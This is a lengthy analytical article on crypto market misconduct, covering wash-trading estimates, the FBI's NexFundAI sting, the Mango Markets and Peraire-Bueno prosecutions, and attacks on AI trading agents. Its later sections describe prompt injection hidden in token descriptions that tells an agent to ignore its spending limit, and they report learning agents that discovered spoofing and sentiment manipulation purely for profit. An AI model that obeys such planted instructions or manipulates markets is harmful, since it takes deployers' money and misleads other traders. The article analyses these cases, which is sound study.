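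Johnson reasons that round trips have an innocent explanation in an order book but usually not in a pool. A market maker in an order book profits from round trips by buying at one price and selling slightly higher, while a trader in a pool pays the fee both ways. Johnson removes sandwich attacks first, because they also look like round trips.

The reasoning is less convincing for arbitrage. A trader may buy ETH from a pool when it is cheaper there than on a conventional exchange, and sell it back half an hour later when the difference has reversed. The trades in the pool nearly cancel out, and the ledger does not include the matching trades on the conventional exchange. This could explain some of the wash trades that Johnson found in large, popular pairs on Polygon, a low-cost chain. The test also misses anyone who buys from one wallet and sells from another.

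### The Sydney misconduct index

Wash trading is one of four kinds of misconduct that Johnson measured on 11 exchanges between June 2020 and December 2024. The exchanges run on Ethereum, Polygon and Binance Smart Chain. Johnson's thesis chapter on misconduct links $345 billion of trading, about 12% of all volume, to misconduct. The chapter is also the basis of a working paper with Chang and Putniņš.

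| | What Johnson counts | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attacks | The attacker's two trades, if they fall in the same block and differ in size by no more than 1% | $191.8 billion |
| Wash trading | Trades by an address whose purchases and sales nearly cancel out within an hour | $72.7 billion |
| Rug pulls | All trades in a pool whose price rose and then collapsed, whose creator profited, and where trading has stopped | $56.4 billion |
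| Money laundering | Trades by addresses linked to known hacks or funded through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from | $35 billion |

The four figures add up to about $356 billion. Johnson's total is lower because it includes each trade only once, even if the trade fits more than one category, as a wash trade in a rug-pull pool does.

Wash trading accounts for about a fifth of the $345 billion, or roughly 2.5% of all trading on these exchanges. Johnson also gives a figure of 6% and calls wash trading the most widespread form of misconduct. The 6% is higher because it is an average across exchanges that gives small and large ones equal weight. Wash trading made up 33% of trading on Binance Smart Chain's version of Uniswap v2, which handled about $300,000 a day, and 0.8% on Ethereum's Uniswap v3, which handled $1.1 billion a day.

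The $345 billion is trading volume, and the harm was much smaller. A sandwich attacker in the example pool trades about 40,000 USDC to make less than 400. The rug-pull figure includes the victims' own purchases, and Johnson calls the laundering figure an upper bound because many people use Tornado Cash lawfully, for privacy.

A few extreme cases account for much of the wash-trading total. One Ethereum address produced over $10 billion of it, typically by buying and selling about $150,000 of a token in a single transaction. Two obscure tokens, Tendies Token and Sickburn Inu, together account for $12.7 billion in about 2,300 trades. On Binance Smart Chain, the largest wash trader fitted nearly 100 swaps into one transaction, which needs far less capital.

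Johnson found little sign that misconduct drives other users away. Traders can avoid suspicious pools, and honest depositors earn fees on fake trades as well as real ones. Depositors may therefore have little reason to complain about wash trading.

### Comparing the estimates

| | Coverage | What counts | Wash trading found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and Weintraud | IDEX and EtherDelta, 2017–2020 | Closed groups whose positions barely change | $159 million |
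| Solidus Labs | About 30,000 pools on Ethereum, from 2020 to 2023 | Self-trades by token issuers and pool depositors | At least $2 billion |
| Gan and colleagues | 98,945 Uniswap pools on Ethereum | Linked addresses that buy and sell almost at once | $27.5 billion |
| Johnson | 11 exchanges on three chains, 2020–2024 | Single addresses whose trades cancel out within an hour | $72.7 billion |

*Majority of DEX Liquidity Pools Manipulated by Wash Trading* (Lambert, 2023) reports that Solidus Labs found wash trading in 67% of the pools it sampled, although the firm's dollar figure is low. Most pools hold obscure tokens with little trading, so wash trading can affect most pools and still make up a small share of volume.

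More surprisingly, Johnson finds $51.2 billion of wash trading on Ethereum's two main Uniswap versions, nearly twice Gan and colleagues' total, despite not linking addresses and describing the result as a lower bound. Johnson's longer time window, which allows trades up to an hour apart to count, probably explains part of the gap. It includes slower wash trades but also more arbitrage. Neither figure is clearly better, and both depend on a few choices about what counts as a round trip.

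*A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) shows how much the choice of test matters. It applies three tests to meme coins, tokens that trade mainly on jokes and publicity, and finds strong evidence of 1,014 instances of wash trading in 282 tokens. Only one of the tests, which looks for traders who take no market risk, picked up about three-quarters of them.

### The market makers and the FBI's token

In May 2024 the FBI created a company and a token, both called NexFundAI, and opened a pool for the token on Uniswap. Undercover investigators then approached firms that advertised themselves as market makers. In October, federal prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies. Three of the firms, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, had allegedly agreed to wash trade the FBI's token. Prosecutors accused a fourth firm, Gotbit, of wash trading for other clients since 2018.

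The investigators obtained unusually direct evidence of intent. A CLS Global employee explained on a video call that the firm's algorithm traded with itself "from multiple wallets so it's not visible", and added, "I know that it's wash trading". Gotbit kept spreadsheets comparing the volume it created with the market's own volume. MyTrade gave clients a dashboard for choosing how much fake volume they wanted each day.

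Kaiko examined the same trades on the ledger. The issuer had sent tokens to one market maker's wallet, which spread them among dozens of others. More than a quarter of the 485 wallets had received their first funds in the same block as at least five others. Purchases and sales in the pool nearly matched each day. Two wallets that never dealt with each other made identical trades at the same times, and both had received funds from the same third wallet. Even without the recordings, these patterns would have been suspicious, but they would not have shown who owned the wallets.

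Several defendants pleaded guilty, including Zhou. In April 2025 a judge ordered CLS Global to pay $428,059 and barred it from US crypto markets during three years' probation, according to *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. CLS Global is registered in the United Arab Emirates and had no staff in the United States. In June, Gotbit forfeited about $23 million and had to stop operating. Its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, was sentenced to eight months in prison, which he had already served since his arrest in Portugal the previous October.

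The SEC's parallel civil cases were less successful. In March 2026 the agency dropped its claims against five defendants, according to Corso's *SEC Walks Away From Five Crypto Wash Trading Cases* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for March 2026* (2026) lists Gotbit among the dismissals, but in July the SEC filed a proposed settlement that would bar Gotbit from issuing or trading securities (SEC, *Gotbit Consulting LLC a/k/a Gotbit Hedge Fund and Fedor Kedrov*, 2026). However, all three people who led the SEC's enforcement division this year named wash trading as a priority, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

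In another case, the SEC accused the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun and several companies of wash trading. Morrison Foerster reports that one of the companies, Rainberry, agreed in March 2026 to pay $10 million without admitting the allegations, and the SEC dropped the rest of the case. The settlement used a provision of the Securities Act of 1933 that requires only negligence. It covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities, so it could apply to an issuer that sells tokens to the public, but it would not apply to every trader in a pool.

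### How well the offence fits a public chain

Liability for wash trading depends on whether the trades were a sham and whether the trader meant them to mislead. It does not require a client or confidential information. The law on front-running, by contrast, mostly depends on a relationship of trust, which a searcher on a public chain often does not have with the victim.

Public records help answer the first question. They also provide a weaker defence than in front-running cases, because a buyer can see a token's volume on the ledger but not that one firm controls the wallets behind it. CLS Global offered this concealment as part of its service. There is also no obvious business reason to buy a token and sell it back to the same pool seconds later, whereas a sandwich attacker can at least claim to be competing for a place in the block.

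Wash trades on AMMs are hard to fit within section 9(a)(1) of the Exchange Act, which covers trades with no change of real owner. If other people have deposited assets in the pool, they gain a share in whatever the wash trader sells to it until the trader buys it back, so ownership does change. The SEC's complaint against Gotbit also covered other trades that "served no economic purpose". The proposed settlement relies instead on sections 9(a)(2) and 10(b), which suit cases where a trader fakes activity to induce others to buy.

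If the token is a digital commodity, the wash-sale ban in the Commodity Exchange Act does not cover ordinary token swaps, so the CFTC would have to allege fraud. Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, as they did in Boston. This may be easier to prove than in the Mango Markets case, because fake volume misleads people who then spend money, while Eisenberg's alleged victim was a program with no rule against manipulation.

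In the EU, wash trades are a clear example of false signals about demand, and a regulator can impose a fine without proving intent. But many of the obscure tokens in these studies fall outside MiCA because nobody has asked a regulated platform to list them. An issuer who fakes volume to win a listing comes within the rules once it applies for one. Unique NFTs are also excluded, but Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes suggest that very heavy wash trading in them could count as manipulation of the ordinary token used to pay for them.

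In the United States, traders who wash trade only for rewards may lack the purpose that section 9(a)(1) requires, because they create a false appearance of activity but may not care whether anyone believes it. An AI agent may also lack that purpose if it accidentally trades with itself or with another agent that has the same deployer.

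## Fraud and manipulation aimed at automated programs

Wash traders fake activity to mislead people about a token, while other schemes target programs, for example by getting them to lend too much against a token or to buy one that nobody else wants. US prosecutors have taken two prominent cases of this kind to trial. One was against Avraham Eisenberg, over the lending platform Mango Markets, and the other against the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who set a trap for sandwich bots. In both cases the trial judge found no evidence of a false statement and pointed to the lack of rules on the system where the money changed hands.

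### Borrowing against an inflated price

Mango Markets, a platform on Solana, let users trade perpetual futures and borrow other users' deposits against the value of their accounts, including profits they had not yet cashed in. The program valued accounts using an oracle that took prices from outside exchanges. Few people traded the platform's own token, MNGO, so a modest amount of buying could move its price.

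In October 2022 Eisenberg used one Mango account to sell a very large number of MNGO perpetuals to another account he controlled. The buying account had a long position, which gains when the price rises, and the selling account had a matching short position, which loses the same amount. He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied the oracle's prices. The reported price rose more than tenfold, and the long account showed a large profit. He borrowed against that profit and withdrew over $100 million in other people's crypto-assets, all within about half an hour.

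The following table uses round numbers to show why matched positions helped. One account buys 400 million contracts from the other at $0.04 each.

| MNGO price | Long account | Short account | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $0.14 | +$40 million | −$40 million | 0 |
| $0.54 | +$200 million | −$200 million | 0 |

The trader would gain nothing if both accounts had to be settled, but the trader can abandon the short account, which contains only a few million dollars in collateral. If the program lends half the value of the long account's profit, the trader can withdraw $100 million, leaving depositors with a claim on a position that loses its value once the buying stops.

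Pushing up the price can cost far less than the loan is worth. In a constant-product pool containing $1 million in dollars, raising the token's price from $0.04 to $0.54 takes about $2.7 million, and the buyer gets tokens in return. The exchanges Eisenberg used kept order books instead, but a relatively small purchase can also raise the price sharply when the order book is thin.

An oracle can resist this kind of manipulation by reporting an average price over time. If MNGO trades at $0.54 for five minutes and at $0.04 for the other twenty-five, a half-hour average gives about $0.12. The manipulator then has to hold the price up for longer while other holders sell into the rise. But the average also lags behind a genuine crash, so the lending program liquidates bad loans too late. Other oracles take the median price across several exchanges, so the manipulator has to move the price on more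 than half of them. Taking prices from three exchanges did not protect Mango, because Eisenberg bought on all three.

### The three convictions and why they fell

The U.S. Department of Justice called the prosecution its first case of open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions.

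The two commodities convictions failed on venue, the rule that prosecutors must bring a case in a district where an essential part of the crime took place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors relied on two connections to the New York district. AscendEX, one of the three exchanges, used a contractor whose Manhattan staff had helped to identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO from the platform. Subramanian found both insufficient, but he accepted the theory that Eisenberg had manipulated the price. goodcrypto's *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* predicts that venue will cause similar trouble in MEV cases, because public chains are global and have no central location.

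Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show a false statement. The prosecution's case depended on Eisenberg having implied, by borrowing, that the account's value was genuine and that the withdrawal was a loan. But Mango had no rules on manipulation or repayment, so using its borrowing function did not clearly imply either. According to WilmerHale, this argument fits a wider pattern in which prosecutors look for an implicit misrepresentation in the trades, or a duty of confidence between parties dealing at arm's length, because manipulation that consists only of trading is hard to charge.

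Eisenberg had already returned about $67 million to the platform's token holders, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. He received a four-year sentence for a separate conviction for possessing child sexual abuse material. The government could still retry him on the commodities charges. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the government had to decide whether to do so, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that the Constitution allows a retrial after a trial in the wrong place.

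In early 2026 prosecutors appealed against the wire-fraud acquittal, arguing that the judge had "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They can appeal because a win would only restore the jury's guilty verdict. News reports up to November 2026 do not mention a decision.

### A trap for sandwich bots

The Peraire-Bueno brothers took about $25 million from the operators of sandwich bots in April 2023. They had set up Ethereum validators, and they waited until one was due to propose a block. They then sent bait transactions that looked like ordinary orders to buy thinly traded tokens. The bots responded by preparing bundles that would buy the tokens first, let the bait order push the price up, and then sell.

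A bundle normally protects the bot because either all of its transactions execute or none do, but Ethereum itself does not enforce this. The protection depends on the relay keeping a block's contents secret until the proposer has signed. A flaw in the relay software, which developers have since fixed, let the brothers see the contents too early. They kept the bots' purchases in the block, removed their own bait, and sold the bots tokens they had acquired beforehand.

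Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and 10,000 USDC, and the person who sets the trap already owns 900,000 tokens. Ignoring fees, the pool changes as follows:

| | Tokens in pool | USDC in pool | Quoted price (USDC per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Bot buys 900,000 tokens for 90,000 USDC | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| Trap-setter sells 900,000 tokens | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

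The trap-setter receives the 90,000 USDC that the bot paid in. The bot still has 900,000 tokens, but selling them to the pool would bring in only about 4,700 USDC. The bot made a real purchase at the formula's price, and lost money because the rest of its bundle never ran.

Prosecutors charged both brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder the proceeds. They said the brothers had planned the operation for months and that the theft took 12 seconds. According to *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million* (Pearl, 2026), the bots apparently belonged to three operators, and only one person, David Yakira, came forward as an alleged victim.

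### The dispute over the "honest validator"

Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, which is a false or misleading statement important enough to influence the recipient's decision. The brothers had not spoken to the bots' operators, so prosecutors had to find the misrepresentation in the brothers' conduct. According to a brief the DeFi Education Fund (2025) submitted to the court, the prosecutors' main theory was that anyone acting as a validator implicitly promises to behave as a legitimate one. Ethereum's technical specifications call a validator that follows the protocol an "honest validator". The brothers broke the supposed promise by opening and rearranging a block they were meant to publish unseen.

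Prosecutors also compared the bait to spoofing, because the brothers sent orders they never meant to execute. Appeals courts have held that a spoof order can be fraudulent because it conveys false information about supply or demand. The bait orders signalled to the bots that someone was about to buy.

In a joint motion to dismiss, which Steptoe has published, the brothers argued that they had no fair notice that their conduct was criminal, and that the indictment alleged no material misrepresentation and no loss of property in the traditional sense. At trial their lawyers presented the operation as a legitimate trading strategy against bots that make money from other users.

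The DeFi Education Fund, a non-profit that lobbies for decentralised finance, supported the brothers' argument that they lacked fair notice. Validators do not have to accept any terms of use, and the network influences them only through rewards and penalties. The Fund relied on *United States v. Matthews* (1986), in which the Second Circuit overturned a conviction for omitting uncharged criminal conduct from a document sent to shareholders, because no rule clearly required its disclosure. Nathaniel Chastain's case also helped this argument, because the same court recently objected to vague standards of honesty in it, as Steptoe's *Second Circuit Vacates Conviction in Crypto Insider Trading Case* describes.

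Coin Center's *Amicus brief in support of Peraire Buenos objections to honest validator theory* argued that "honest" participation in a blockchain includes aggressive competition between block producers. Ethereum fines validators for certain violations, such as producing conflicting blocks, by destroying some of their locked-up ether. Prosecutors could treat these fines as evidence of a rule. The Fund replied that penalties and technical specifications are too vague to define a crime. A fine can also be understood as the cost of a tactic that the network tolerates, although "tolerates" is an odd word for conduct that the software is designed to deter.

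The fair-notice argument is limited because fraud is a general offence, and legislators do not have to list every new way of lying. The Fund accepted that tricking someone into handing over control of a digital wallet is ordinary wire fraud. The question was therefore whether the brothers had lied, and without an agreed rule it was hard to say what they had promised by sending their messages.

The Fund argued that if any statute fitted such a charge, it was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Prosecutors believed that the brothers had wrongly used software to obtain a block's hidden contents, which resembles unauthorised access to a computer. But that law is also narrow. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break it by searching a database for a forbidden purpose, because he was entitled to use the database.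 The relevant hacking offence generally carries up to five years in prison for a first offender acting for financial gain, compared with up to 20 for wire fraud.

### From a hung jury to an acquittal

The jury heard three weeks of evidence in New York in the autumn of 2025 and deliberated for three days, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). The lawyers disagreed about what state of mind the offence required. DL News reported that prosecutors said the brothers could be guilty "even if they didn't know" that their actions were illegal. Ignorance of the law is generally no defence to fraud, but the prosecution must prove intent to defraud, and someone who sincerely believes that a tactic is fair may lack that intent. Jurors told the judge that they were under stress and losing sleep. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November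 because they were still divided.

Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, even when viewing the evidence in the way most favourable to the government. The related charges failed too. She also noted that the brothers' trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct."

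That remark matches the distinction the DeFi Education Fund had drawn between Ethereum and the exchanges in spoofing cases. Traders on a futures exchange agree to rules that require every order to be a genuine offer to trade, so placing an order implies an intent to trade, which a spoofer doesn't have. Ethereum's users agree to no such rule, so a pending transaction does not come with the same assurance. Case law gives the distinction some support, but spoofing convictions have not rested on exchange rules alone. In Michael Coscia's case, the appeals court also called the orders deceptive because they created an illusion of market movement. On that reasoning, a bait order could mislead even on a network without such rules.

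Clarke also said she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. The case against the brothers is over, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the government cannot appeal against an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury has deadlocked. The Second Circuit will therefore not review Clarke's reasoning in this case. Other judges do not have to follow it, but Eisenberg's appeal could lead the Second Circuit to rule on a similar question.

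### Whether a program can be deceived

In ordinary language, to deceive someone is to give them a false belief. A fixed-rule program has no beliefs and produces the output its code specifies for each input. Mango's lending program received the price that people were actually paying for MNGO on the three exchanges at that moment, and it correctly calculated a borrowing limit from that price. The program went wrong because its designers had assumed that the market price would be a good measure of the collateral's value.

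Subramanian's reasoning for the wire-fraud acquittal depended on Mango's lack of relevant rules, not on the fact that a program made the loan. *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal* (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, 2025) instead attributes the acquittal to Mango's automation. On that broader reading, anyone who dealt only with software would be safe from a fraud charge. But if Mango had required each borrower to confirm that they had not manipulated the price of their collateral, a manipulator who ticked the box would have made a false statement, even if no person read it before the program released the money.

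Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a false representation can be made to a system or device that responds to communications without human involvement, and the offence does not require that anyone was deceived. A UK prosecutor in a case like Eisenberg's would still have to identify the false representation. The Act covers implied representations, but it does not specify what a person implies by buying a token or using a borrowing function.

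A court could also consider the people who rely on the program. Mango's depositors left their assets in the pool because they expected loans to be properly backed, and the bots' operators chose to react to pending orders automatically, so both groups could have been misled through their software. But they may never have seen the message. Eisenberg took the money within half an hour, and the Peraire-Buenos took theirs within one twelve-second slot, so their targets had little or no chance to form a belief about the trades.

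### Manipulation without a false statement

CFTC Rule 180.1, like the SEC rule on which it is modelled, covers deceptive conduct as well as false statements and misleading omissions. A manipulation case can therefore rest on trades alone, as long as they were deceptive.

The CFTC's case against the food company Kraft shows how a real purchase can be deceptive. The agency alleged that Kraft bought $90 million of wheat futures, which suggested that it would take delivery, when it wanted to push down the price of wheat elsewhere. In 2015 a federal judge in Chicago held that Rule 180.1 requires fraud, but allowed the case to continue because the position could have sent the market a false signal about demand. Kraft was not accused of making any false statement about the trades.

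Eisenberg's purchases fit this reasoning fairly well. A buyer normally wants a low price, but Eisenberg profited from paying more, because each increase raised the borrowing limit on Mango. The purchases therefore gave a false picture of what other people thought MNGO was worth. In a securities case, *ATSI Communications v. Shaar Fund* (2007), the Second Circuit similarly described manipulation as activity that aims to deceive investors about how others in the market have valued a security. This test is awkward to apply when prices are used mainly by programs. Eisenberg needed only the oracle to pick up the price, whether or not any investor believed it.

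The older offence of price manipulation avoids the problem because it does not require deception. It is usually hard to prove intent and to show that the price was artificial. Eisenberg's matched positions and immediate withdrawals made both much easier to show, since his purchases would have made little sense without the loan. His trades resembled those of Neil Phillips, who moved an exchange rate in one market to trigger a payment in another.

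The same offence would fit the Peraire-Bueno trap less well, because the bait orders never executed and the bots' own purchases raised the prices. A prosecutor would have to argue that the brothers caused those purchases by exploiting predictable software. Rule 180.1 might work better, because it also covers deceptive schemes that do not produce an artificial price. But a court could reject that charge too if it agreed with Clarke that the transactions misrepresented nothing.

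An EU regulator would not have to show that anyone was deceived, but the scope of MiCA's market-abuse rules would be an obstacle. The rules did not yet apply when either event took place, and many tokens traded thinly enough for an oracle attack or a trap would still fall outside them.

### What platform rules can change

The two acquittals give platforms a reason to adopt written rules. A ban on manipulation or a clear duty to repay loans would help show what a user promises by trading. Such rules would also give users the notice that the defence said was missing on Ethereum.

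However, a DEX cannot easily make everyone accept its rules. It can ask visitors to its website to agree to terms, but traders can bypass the site and send transactions straight to the underlying program. The developers could build an agreement into the program, so that no loan goes ahead unless the borrower signs a specific statement. This would produce a clearer record of agreement than website terms. It would help less with a network such as Ethereum, because no single developer controls the conditions for becoming a validator and a relay can set terms only for its users.

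Rules matter less when the charge is theft through a software flaw rather than a broken promise. In September 2026, another Manhattan jury heard a case over the loss of about $53 million from Uranium Finance, a DEX with bugs in its code. The defence argued that the government could not show who was at the keyboard, according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*.

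### Trades that target AI agents

Neither judge had to consider an AI trading agent. Mango's program and the sandwich bots followed fixed rules and responded to prices and transactions. An AI agent can also read news, social-media posts and issuers' descriptions of their tokens. Suppose a deployer gives an agent 100,000 USDC and tells it to buy promising new tokens. Someone could try to get that money in at least three ways.

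| Method | Closest precedent | What the rulings leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a token to push up its price, so that the agent follows | Eisenberg | Whether a price move aimed at software deceives anyone; price manipulation does not require deception |
| Send a bait order that the agent is likely to react to | Peraire-Bueno | Whether such an order misrepresents anything on a venue that has rules |
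| Publish a false announcement that a large exchange will list the token | Ordinary fraud | Whether it matters that only the agent read it |

The false announcement is the easiest to prosecute because it is an untrue statement of fact that the fraudster would make to obtain the deployer's money. Neither ruling protects people who lie in words to an automated system. A defendant could still argue that the agent has no beliefs and that the deployer never saw the announcement. But the deployer chose the agent to read such material and act on it, much as an investor might rely on an assistant.

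Materiality may raise a new problem, because an AI agent can give weight to details that a person would ignore. A token's name or an odd phrase in its description might be enough to make an agent buy. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court drew on a definition under which a fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important, or if the speaker knows that this particular recipient is likely to do so. The second part of the definition could cover a fraudster who has tested an agent and knows which false details influence it. It would not cover someone who uses true details, even if they affect the agent irrationally.

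Attackers can also hide instructions in text that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a token description might include an instruction to ignore the agent's spending limit and buy. An instruction is neither true nor false, so it fits poorly with an offence based on false statements, unless the attacker makes it look like it came from the deployer. Hacking law may fit better, because it also covers people who intentionally damage a computer system without authorisation by sending it commands. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that a sentence in a public token description counts as such a command and that a bad trade counts as damage.

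## Whether AI trading agents manipulate markets without being told to

AI trading agents might manipulate markets even if their deployers ask only for profit. In simulated markets, learning programs have discovered spoofing and other abusive strategies because they were profitable. There is much less evidence from real trading, and most of it concerns whether agents make money. On public chains, it is also easy to confuse agents that trade with tokens that are only named after one.

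### Agent tokens and agents that trade

Many crypto projects sell a token named after an AI agent. The token's price depends on demand for it, and buying it does not give the agent money to invest for the buyer. If the agent trades at all, it uses a separate fund called a treasury.

Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, surveyed more than 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects and classed 1,035 of them as trading or investment agents. They also examined ten prominent projects of different types. Only three traded with pooled funds, while two placed users' money in interest-earning programs and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but Yu and colleagues could not tell from the ledger whether a model or a person had started each trade.

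Developers also described limited autonomy. Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents and their tokens, had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, but its team said that most of them only made basic connections to other services. The team behind ElizaOS, a widely used toolkit for building agents, said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.)

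The tokens were worth far more than the funds the agents managed. Axelrod's token was worth $22.7 million at its peak, while its treasury never held more than $2,244. Eliza, the largest project, had a token that peaked at $2.7 billion and a treasury that peaked at $23 million. By the end of February 2026, 11 agent treasuries on Solana were up by a combined $34.3 million, including unrealised gains. The 925,323 wallets that had held the matching tokens were down by $191.7 million, after being up by more than $2 billion. These losses are poor evidence of how well or honestly the agents traded, because the holders had mostly bet on the tokens.

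### What trading agents have done with real money

A better record comes from data published by DX Research Group, a company that runs trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 vaults, which are accounts that users funded with real ETH and left to agents. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents traded 12 meme coins in Uniswap pools on Base. Owners adjusted settings such as risk and trade size, and could write a strategy. About every five minutes, the language model Qwen3-235B chose to buy, sell or wait, without asking the owner.

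The agents carried out about 300,000 on-chain actions and traded about $20 million. 16.2% of the vaults finished in profit, and the median vault lost about half its starting value. The platform's 2.3% fee on every swap made frequent trading expensive. General-purpose agents have also struggled in the stock market. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that an agent with only public prices and news is unlikely to beat a simple trend-following rule.

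The company's next group of agents traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid from June 2026, with about 100 active at a time. Over one week in August, 15% of them were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of other small accounts. Most of these agents traded with pretend money at live prices, so their trades could not have moved the market or manipulated it.

The agents on Base could affect prices, and they often acted together. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. The agents used the same model and saw similar market data, so they could have made the same choice without any plan to move the price. On the ledger, however, their trades could look like an organised pump-and-dump, in which traders push up a price and then sell to latecomers.

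This record cannot show whether agents would manipulate a market if they had the means. The agents on Base traded in pools, which have no resting orders to spoof, and they could only buy, sell or wait. They could not submit bundles or bid for a particular place in a block.

### Learning to spoof

Most experiments on manipulation use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used this method to study what encourages traders to spoof. The model included spoofing from the start, so the learner did not have to discover it.

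In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether a learning agent would discover spoofing on its own. The agent traded in a simulated stock market with an order book and 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 traded partly at random, 500 compared the price with their own estimate of the share's value, and ten fast traders predicted price changes from the balance of buy and sell orders. The agent's reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. It could buy at the market price, place a bid slightly below it, sell its shares, cancel its orders or do nothing.

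After ten simulated days of training, the learner typically bought shares and then placed large bids below the market price. The fast traders took these bids as demand and pushed the price up. The learner then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. Byrd compared its average daily profit with that of other traders in the same market and scored each one with a program trained to recognise spoofing, where 1 means certain spoofing:

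| Trader | Average daily profit | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rules written by Byrd | $517 | 0.00 |
| Learner that could only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.00 |
| Spoofing rules written by Byrd | $48,627 | 0.84 |
| Learner with all actions | $23,644 to $120,997 | 0.76 |

Byrd set the size of the full learner's bids, and the learner's profit varied with that size. The learner also occasionally made very large losses, probably when other traders accepted bids it should have cancelled.

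The experiment shows that a program can learn to spoof when its only goal is profit. However, the market made spoofing easy to discover, because Byrd chose the large bids and ten of the other traders followed the order book without learning to distrust it. On a real exchange, traders who lost money to the same false orders every day would probably stop reacting to them. The comparison with the restricted learner is also weaker evidence than the profits suggest, because that learner could not place any resting orders, honest or false.

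### Learning to pump and dump

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a market in which a trader can profit just by moving the price. In the model, a trade of size v moves the price permanently by θ·v^0.1, where θ is a small constant. Because the exponent is far below 1, large trades move the price only slightly more than small ones. Twenty purchases of one unit each raise the price by 20θ, while a single sale of twenty units lowers it by only 1.35θ. Each trade also has a cost that grows with its size, so the strategy works only with small trades.

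The learner had 21 steps and had to finish with no holdings. After 500 practice rounds, it bought in the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last. In 1,000 test rounds, this earned a small but statistically significant profit when volatility was low or moderate. It earned no significant profit at the highest volatility level, which Tsaknaki and colleagues had estimated from Microsoft's share price.

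The design also partly determined the result. The learner had to end with the same holdings it started with, so manipulation was its only source of expected profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues trace the initial buying to the reward formula, which favours a purchase at each step. When they reversed a sign in the formula, the learner sold first.

This strategy would fail in a constant-product pool. Ignoring fees, the price depends only on the pool's holdings, so a trader who buys in twenty steps and sells everything back recovers the original payment. With a 0.3% fee, the trader loses money. A pump-and-dump on an AMM therefore needs another party to react, such as buyers who follow the rising price or a lending program that accepts the token as collateral.

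In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learner a way to produce such a reaction. The learner traded eight shares and an index fund in a simulation that replayed real Nasdaq orders. It also chose how positive or negative a language model's social-media posts should be. Another program read the posts and bought or sold according to their tone. The learner was rewarded according to the change in its portfolio's value and had no information about what its choice of tone meant.

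The learner made an average profit of about $533 when it could not post and $803 when it could, an increase of 50%. The program that read the posts lost 14% more. Byrd concludes that the learner had found a way to move prices by steering the posts. But the standard deviation of profits was over $1,000 for eight of the nine securities, so some of the $270 increase may be chance. Byrd also measured these profits on the same periods used for training. In an earlier test without posts, most of the learner's profit disappeared when it traded at a later time of day.

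### One agent for each trading objective

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained separate agents to represent a cautious arbitrageur, a retail trader who follows trends, and a manipulator. They used hourly prices for three crypto-assets from March 2024 to February 2026. Each agent could be out of the market, half invested or fully invested. The manipulator represented both front-running and wash trading. It received a bonus for changing its position, as in Aldridge's other study of automated markets.

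The manipulator had the fewest periods of heavy losses, but they lasted longest, while the trend-follower's were frequent and short. Aldridge and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators should target particular kinds of behaviour instead of setting the same volatility or turnover limits for everyone.

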